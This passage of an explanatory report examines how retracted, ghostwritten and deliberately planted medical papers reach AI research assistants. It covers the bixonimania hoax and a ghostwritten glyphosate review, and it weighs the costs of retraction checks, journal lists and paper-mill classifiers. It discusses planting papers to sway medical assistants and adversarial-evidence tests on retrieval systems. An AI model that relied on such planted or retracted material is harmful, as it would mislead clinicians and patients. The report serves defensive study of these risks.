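That conclusion holds only if the chatbots saw the confession, and they may not have. The earliest answers predate at least one of the preprints. The abstract of *Bixonimania* is also much more sober than the rest of the paper. It describes "fifty participants", a control group and a statistically significant result, while the phrase "made-up individuals" appears only in the full text. Apart from a pun in the title, the only clues are the wavelengths and skin types in the abstract. An assistant that read nothing else would have had little reason to suspect a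 hoax. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model ignored the jokes or never received them.

This hardly matters for deliberate planting, because a serious fake would contain no jokes. A bigger uncertainty is whether a model would still rely on a planted passage when most of the other passages contradicted it. Computer scientists have begun to study this in the laboratory by giving assistants deliberately misleading health documents, as in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025). These tests leave out the editors and readers whom a published paper has to get past.

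### Amplification by citation

The *Cureus* paper shows that some researchers will cite a planted paper without reading it properly. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. That is plausible, but she does not compare the chatbots' answers before and after the citation. Chatbots had been describing bixonimania for seven months before the *Cureus* paper came out, so the citation was not necessary for them to do so.

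One known journal citation in two years is also not much. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that other authors cited the preprints and that reviewers caught the citations, but nobody can check this. The Tin Man report got no citations. Paper-mill papers collect far more, partly because mills cite their own products, and someone who plants a single paper has no such network. The accidental cases show how far a claim can spread once researchers take it up, but they are little help in predicting whether researchers will take up a particular claim.

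### Papers placed by industry

Companies have been placing papers in the medical literature for decades. A company that secretly writes a favourable review of its own product wants to change what readers think about one question. Paper mills have no such aim, so these companies are a closer model for deliberate planting, although their intended readers are scientists, doctors and regulators rather than AI assistants.

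The best-documented recent case is a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published it in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in 2000 and concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". In 2017 a lawsuit made public internal emails from Monsanto, which developed Roundup. In one, an employee suggested that Monsanto could save money on a new paper by writing it itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

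The journal retracted the review in November 2025, eight years after the emails came out. Most of that time passed before the journal's co-editor received a complaint. He told Retraction Watch that the first one reached him in July 2025, and the editors finished their investigation in a month (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). The complaint came from Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. The retraction notice also says that Monsanto may have made undisclosed payments to the authors, according to extracts published by the nutrition researcher Marion Nestle.

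By then the review had 614 citations. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), Kaurov and Oreskes rank it in the top 0.1% of papers on the subject by citations. They write that a Monsanto employee had hoped it would become "'the' reference" on Roundup's safety, and that most of the papers citing it do not mention its origins. Several Wikipedia editors tried to note the ghostwriting in articles that mention the review, but higher-level editors kept the notes out. Editors justified citing the review by saying that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it. Kaurov and Oreskes point out that Wikipedia is in the training data of many AI models.

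This complicates the argument about competition. Glyphosate is the opposite of a data void, with hundreds of toxicity studies, yet one ghostwritten review became a standard reference. Unlike the bixonimania preprints, it had real scientists as named authors, appeared in an established journal and summarised other research, which makes reviews convenient to cite. A tool that ranks papers by citations would put it near the top. Competition protects a well-studied topic against an outsider with a few weak documents, but much less against a company with money, expert co-authors and 25 years.

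Experts disagree about how much difference the review made. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Kaurov said a 2024 New Zealand public health guideline still used the review to support a statement about low acute toxicity. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, thinks the review probably had a significant influence on decisions about glyphosate. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist at the University of Auckland, considers its effect on current decisions minimal because regulators examine so many other studies. The US Environmental Protection Agency said its new assessment would not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

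Hidden authorship also does not make the review's conclusion false. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while regulators in the US, the European Union and elsewhere have judged it safe as normally used. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the paper's acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's role. In July 2026, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argued in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse the retraction because nobody had shown a scientific flaw. Several of them list industry or consultancy affiliations. They are right that the retraction mostly concerns authorship, although the journal also criticised the review for relying on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. The journal has refused to reverse the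 retraction.

One of the signatories, Helmut Greim, led a 2015 review of glyphosate. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating that review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland over claims that Monsanto ghostwrote them, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland and one of Greim's co-authors stand by their papers. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and points out that Greim's paper listed a Monsanto employee as an author. Another signatory edits the journal that published both papers.

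Drug companies have used ghostwriters too. In the 2000s thousands of women sued Wyeth after taking its hormone replacement drugs and developing breast cancer. The court filings revealed dozens of ghostwritten reviews and commentaries, as Rationale Magazine's *We risk a deluge of AI-written ‘science’ pushing corporate interests* (2025) recounts.

In both cases the evidence of ghostwriting came from company files that a court made public. Nothing in the text of the glyphosate review would have revealed the ghostwriting to an assistant, and for 25 years a retraction check would not have flagged the paper. A company that wanted to influence medical assistants today could use the same method without knowing how the assistants search.

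## What can builders and users do, and what does each measure cost?

Builders can remove most labelled retractions with free public data. Unreliable papers that no journal has retracted are much harder to remove, because every method of finding them also excludes sound research.

### Matching the corpus to retraction data

A builder should start by comparing every paper in the corpus with the Retraction Watch database. The data is free, and programs can download or query it, so Tay sees no excuse for not using it. A program can match papers by both DOI and PubMed number, so that a mistake in one doesn't hide a retraction. It should list expressions of concern separately, because they call for a warning, not removal.

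Zotero, a program for storing references, has checked its users' libraries against Retraction Watch since 2019, according to the forum thread *Retracted articles*. Another thread, *Retracted Items*, shows how matching can go wrong. In one case, Oxford University Press had corrected a DOI but the Retraction Watch entry still had the old one, so Zotero's developers planned to fix the match by hand. In another, a journal had replaced a 2011 paper after a publishing mistake, and a user who already had the corrected version kept getting a large red warning about it. If a builder's system deleted flagged papers automatically, it would remove the corrected version, and users would see no warning that might prompt them to report the error.

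One source of retraction data is not enough because databases disagree. In a study described by Library Learning Space (2024), databases such as PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science consistently marked fewer than half of 441 retracted public health papers. The safest rule is to treat a paper as retracted if any one of PubMed, Crossref or Retraction Watch marks it as retracted. This rule will mislabel a few papers, which a person can check.

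Even all three sources together will miss some retractions. Retraction Watch's co-founder Ivan Oransky avoids calling its database comprehensive because entries have to be made by hand to be accurate, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025).

### Refreshing the data

The Retraction Watch database held more than 63,000 retractions in February 2026 (TU Hamburg, 2026) and had passed 68,000 by mid-November, which is about 130 new entries a week across all fields. A builder who updates their copy every three months would be missing up to 1,700 of them just before each update, compared with about 130 for a weekly update.

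A weekly update should take little work, because the builder only has to relabel or delete the matching records in the search index. Saved answers need checking too. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* points out that a journal may retract a paper while a review that uses it is in preparation or in press. A paper cited in a report that a doctor has saved can also be retracted later. The reference manager EndNote already alerts users when a paper in their library is retracted, and an assistant could do the same for papers cited in its saved answers.

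### Excluding retracted papers or warning about them

The builder can remove a retracted paper from searches or keep it with a warning. Removal is safer for ordinary questions, because a model given the paper might leave out the warning. But removal doesn't help someone who asks about the paper itself. Suppose a kidney specialist hears a colleague praise the tavorel trial, the hypothetical retracted study, and asks an assistant about it. If the builder has removed the trial, the assistant may reply that it found no such study, and the specialist could reasonably conclude that the search was poor. The assistant might also find the 2022 review and confirm the 40% figure.

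If the builder keeps the trial, the assistant can explain what happened to it, but only if the answer includes the warning. In Tay's tests, labelling the record correctly did not guarantee this.

Tay therefore recommends adding the label with ordinary code instead of relying on the language model to do it. After the model writes its answer, a program looks up each cited paper and inserts "retracted" beside any match. The builder also gives the model the retraction notice so that the answer can explain why the paper was retracted. Labenbacher and colleagues also think checking the finished answer is more realistic than changing the model.

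A label added by code appears only where there is a citation, so it doesn't help when the model repeats a retracted finding from memory. It also leaves the finding in the answer. A busy doctor who reads "Tavorel slowed the decline by 40% (retracted)" may remember only the number. A stricter program would make the model rewrite the answer without the trial.

The best arrangement for a medical assistant is probably to exclude retracted papers from ordinary searches and keep them on a separate list. If a question contains the title, DOI or PubMed number of a paper on the list, the assistant shows the retraction notice. Tay proposes a similar arrangement that excludes retracted papers by default and has an optional mode that includes them, clearly marked. With the separate list, a vague question about "that kidney trial from 2019" would still not bring up the notice.

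Labenbacher and colleagues think the right choice depends on the product. They say research tools should exclude or clearly flag retracted papers, but accept that a general chatbot may need them for questions about history or research methods.

### What the products do

Elsevier writes in *Scopus with AI* that it has taken "extensive steps to try to exclude all retracted articles" from the assistant's summaries. Clarivate's *Retraction awareness* states more firmly that the Web of Science Research Assistant's responses "exclude retracted papers". The ordinary Web of Science search still shows these papers, with a flag and Retraction Watch's reasons for the retraction. Users can therefore find out why a particular paper was retracted, but they have to know to leave the assistant and use the search.

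| Product | Handling of retracted papers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus AI | Tries to exclude them all | Elsevier's product page |
| Web of Science Research Assistant | Excludes them | Clarivate's website |
| Consensus | Uses retraction data from several sources | Co-founder, 2025 |
| Elicit | Removes those that OpenAlex flags | Company statement, 2025 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA (now part of Asta) | No automatic detection or removal | Company statement, 2025 |
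| OpenEvidence | Unclear | No clear public statement |

The filters in Scopus AI and Web of Science can exclude only papers that someone has labelled. When Suelzer and colleagues checked several years ago, both databases had left many retracted papers unlabelled. Web of Science has since added the Retraction Watch data, which should help. Scopus AI also leaves errata out of its summaries, so a user is unlikely to learn from it that a journal corrected a paper.

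The statements from Consensus, Elicit and Ai2 come from MIT Technology Review and are more than a year old. Only Consensus has a before-and-after test, which showed a large improvement. Elicit said in 2025 that it was still adding sources of retraction data. According to its support site, Elicit's collection holds over 138 million publications from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, so a filter based on OpenAlex alone would let through any retracted paper that OpenAlex had missed.

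OpenEvidence describes labels for its references, but none of them concerns retraction. Independent checks are difficult because the product is restricted to health professionals. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who can't assess the product's sources because she can't get in without a US health provider's number. Lotan and colleagues got access for their audit but did not test whether the references supported the answers.

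### Checking uploaded PDFs

A filter on the corpus doesn't check papers that users upload. Tay suggests that the program extract the DOI from the PDF, look it up in the retraction data and warn the user of any match, even if the file has no retraction stamp. This is the same lookup as before, so adding it takes almost no extra work.

The difficulty is finding the right DOI. Old scans may not have one, and a PDF usually contains dozens of other DOIs in its reference list. The program could look only at the first page and search for the title if it finds no DOI there. If that fails too, it should tell the user that it could not check the paper. Otherwise the user may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the paper is sound.

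### Tracing papers that rely on retracted ones

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, built the Feet of Clay detector, a free tool that finds papers citing retracted work. By February 2026 it had found 1.12 million papers that cited about 12,000 retracted, removed or withdrawn studies, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026). The detector also lists papers that cite work under an expression of concern or work flagged by Cabanac's other detectors, according to Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector*. Readers are asked to confirm real problems on PubPeer.

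In November 2025 Springer Nature published a book chapter on lung cancer that cited 64 studies with a retraction or an expression of concern. The publisher retracted the chapter two months later, though the chapter's authors disagreed. Cabanac told Times Higher Education that he knew of no publisher with a task force to check the reference lists of the works it sells.

However, the number of retracted references is a poor basis for a filter. An earlier count in The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* had 764,000 papers citing retracted work, of which about 5,000 had at least five retracted references. If a builder removed every paper with any retracted references, the corpus could lose hundreds of thousands of papers, including articles that cite Wakefield's vaccine study to criticise it. A threshold of five would keep nearly all of these, but also the tavorel review, which takes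 its main result from its only retracted reference.

LibKey, a service from the library software company Third Iron, shows a notice when an article cites retracted work, but only after the user clicks through to the article. Third Iron explains in *About Article Retractions* that it deliberately left the warning off the link because a paper can cite retracted work for reasons that don't affect its results.

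Checking the sentence that the assistant retrieves would be more useful. If the review states that tavorel slowed kidney decline by 40% and cites the retracted trial, a program could follow that reference and attach a warning to the sentence. The review's other findings would stay available. The check requires full texts with linked references, so it wouldn't work on a corpus of abstracts. It would also miss a later paper that took the 40% from the review and cited only the review.

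### Journal lists

The simplest way to filter papers without a retraction label is by journal, using a blocklist to exclude bad journals or an allowlist to admit only approved ones.

Retraction Watch says its Hijacked Journal Checker, a blocklist, had more than 300 titles in May 2025. The list covers a narrow and fairly clear-cut problem, so it should cause few false alarms if the builder's program compares web addresses or DOIs. Matching by name alone would also exclude the real journals with the same names.

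Blocklists work much less well against paper mills, because mill papers appear in so many journals. Scancar and colleagues' results for cancer research give an idea of the cost. Among the 25 publishers with the most flagged papers, these six had the highest flagged shares:

| Publisher | Cancer papers | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verduci Editore | 4,199 | 2,834 |
| International Scientific Literature | 2,776 | 1,261 |
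| E-Century | 10,510 | 4,620 |
| Spandidos | 49,796 | 19,043 |
| Ivyspring | 10,069 | 3,065 |
| IOS Press | 10,302 | 3,079 |
| Total | 87,652 | 33,902 |

Blocking all six would remove 13% of the 261,245 flagged papers, along with 53,750 papers that the classifier did not flag. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley together published 41% of the flagged papers, and no builder could block those three and still have a useful medical corpus.

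An allowlist such as MEDLINE keeps out most predatory journals, but it misses paper-mill articles published in journals that pass selection. It can also exclude good research from new or local journals, which would mainly affect countries whose journals the big indexes cover poorly.

Ranking can undo some of the benefit of selecting journals. Elsevier's *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)*, updated in July 2026, states that the assistant is instructed to prioritize sources by relevance, recency and citation count. Suspected mill papers do well on citation count, especially in their first few years. Elsevier's main product page, however, states that content is *not* selected by its number of citations. Both could be true if citations play no part in the search but affect which of the results the model uses. A builder could leave citation counts out, but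 would lose a signal that often helps to find important studies.

### A text classifier on one million articles

A classifier judges each paper separately, so it can catch a paper-mill article in a good journal. Adrian Barnett, who helped develop the cancer-paper classifier, called it "a scientific spam filter" in a Queensland University of Technology announcement (QUT, 2026). A builder could use it that way and delete every flagged paper from a corpus of, say, a million articles.

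The result depends on the share of papers that come from mills and on the classifier's two error rates. With a share of 3%, which is the estimate for biology and medicine that Scancar and colleagues cite, the corpus contains 30,000 mill papers and 970,000 sound ones. At the tested sensitivity of 87% and the lower of the two tested specificities, 96%:

mill papers removed = 0.87 × 30,000 = 26,100

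mill papers left = 30,000 − 26,100 = 3,900

sound papers lost = (1 − 0.96) × 970,000 = 38,800

The builder would lose more sound papers than mill papers. The outcome is better if mill papers are more common or the specificity is higher:

| Mill share | Specificity | Mill papers removed | Mill papers left | Sound papers lost | Share of deletions that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96% | 26,100 | 3,900 | 38,800 | 60% |
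| 3% | 99% | 26,100 | 3,900 | 9,700 | 27% |
| 10% | 96% | 87,000 | 13,000 | 36,000 | 29% |
| 10% | 99% | 87,000 | 13,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

Matching the same corpus to retraction data would remove at most about 3,000 papers, if retractions are as common as in recent health research. Roughly 660 of those would be mill products, or 2% of the 30,000 mill papers in the corpus. So the retraction check loses almost no sound research but leaves nearly all the mill papers, while the classifier removes most of them but also discards a lot of sound research. The table also overstates how well the classifier would work on a general medical corpus, which includes other fields and the trials and reviews that the classifier does not cover.

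Most of the false alarms would probably fall on honest researchers in China, because the classifier's training data included so few genuine Chinese papers. Chinese institutions produced 19% of the cancer papers in the study. If the same share of the 970,000 sound papers were Chinese, and the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of those and 0.9% of the rest, the corpus would lose about 29,000 sound papers, 22,000 of them Chinese. The 12% is a guess, so the true imbalance could be much smaller or larger.

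Patients would also be worse off. Stomach and liver cancer are especially common in China, so much of the honest research on them comes from there. An assistant without that research would give worse answers about those diseases.

Three journals are testing the classifier much more cautiously on the manuscripts they receive. Editors investigate flagged manuscripts with other tools and never reject one because of the flag alone. A builder could not do this for a whole corpus. At ten minutes a paper, checking the 64,900 deletions in the first row of the table would take about 10,800 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work. But a builder could check only the flagged papers that the assistant cites most often and rank the others lower instead of deleting them, so that a user who searched for one by name would still find it.

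The journals don't tell authors when a paper is flagged, because mills could then learn which wording to avoid. The builder of an assistant would face the same choice. Publishing the list of excluded papers would help mills get around the filter, but keeping it secret would leave honest authors unable to appeal, or even to find out that their work had been excluded.

### Would these measures stop a planted paper?

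Most of these measures were designed for papers that someone has already exposed or that resemble exposed ones, not for carefully planted papers. The table shows four checks applied to the bixonimania preprints, the *Cureus* paper that cited one of them, and the glyphosate review.

| Measure | Bixonimania preprints | *Cureus* paper | Glyphosate review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction check | Not for almost two years | Not for 16 months | Not for 25 years |
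| Corpus of PubMed abstracts only | Yes | Probably, as the claim was in the discussion | No |
| Check that every reference exists | Probably | No | No |
| Cancer-paper classifier | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Restricting the corpus is the best defence against an outsider who posts documents online. But it excludes what abstracts leave out, such as detailed methods and many side effects, and new findings that have only appeared as preprints. Checking references would probably have exposed the bixonimania preprints, but the next hoaxer could easily cite real papers instead.

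The Feet of Clay detector would catch a planted paper only if it cited retracted work, and anyone planting a paper can avoid that by checking its references in advance. Frequent updates can't prevent someone from planting a paper, but they shorten the time it stays in use after a journal retracts it. None of these measures would have stopped the glyphosate review.

### What a clinician can check in a minute

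An answer may have ten or more references, so a clinician with only a minute should check the one that the main conclusion depends on. The quickest way to do this is to open its PubMed record, where a retracted paper has a large red notice at the top. A clinician with more time can also check the publisher's page. Many PDFs also have a small "Check for updates" badge near the title that links to the paper's current status.

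The Retraction Watch database is another option. TU Hamburg says users can search it for free by DOI, title or author in seconds, without registering. By late November 2026, though, the main database link on Retraction Watch's site led to Crossref's data files on GitLab, which suit a builder better than a doctor with little time.

Some software checks for retractions automatically. When MSK Library staff searched for a retracted breast cancer study, the LibKey Nomad browser extension showed the warning in the search results, before they had opened anything. Zotero and EndNote flag retracted papers in a user's library. The Publication Plan's *How can we prevent retracted research from polluting the literature* (2025) mentions other plug-ins that show whether a paper has comments on PubPeer. These comments can give early warning about a paper that no journal has retracted yet.

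Systematic reviewers have to check every study for retraction, which takes longer than a minute. University of Cincinnati Libraries' *Tips to filter out retracted articles from systematic reviews* describes how to do this in bulk with a citation manager. Reviewers should repeat the check just before publishing their review.

Asking the chatbot whether a paper has been retracted does not replace checking its status independently. Labenbacher and colleagues found that most tools gave wrong or incomplete information even when asked directly.

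When a user asks a chatbot whether a paper has been retracted, a "yes" can still be useful because the user can confirm it by finding the notice, but a "no" means very little. Suppose 0.3% of the papers in a field have been retracted. The best offline model in Thelwall's test recognised 18% of retractions, so its "no" lowers the chance that a paper is retracted only from 0.3% to about 0.25%. If PubMed labels 96% of retracted papers, as the review of ear, nose and throat retractions suggests, a PubMed record without a warning lowers the chance to about 0.01%. The paper may still be unsound, because a paper-mill article that nobody has caught also carries no warning.
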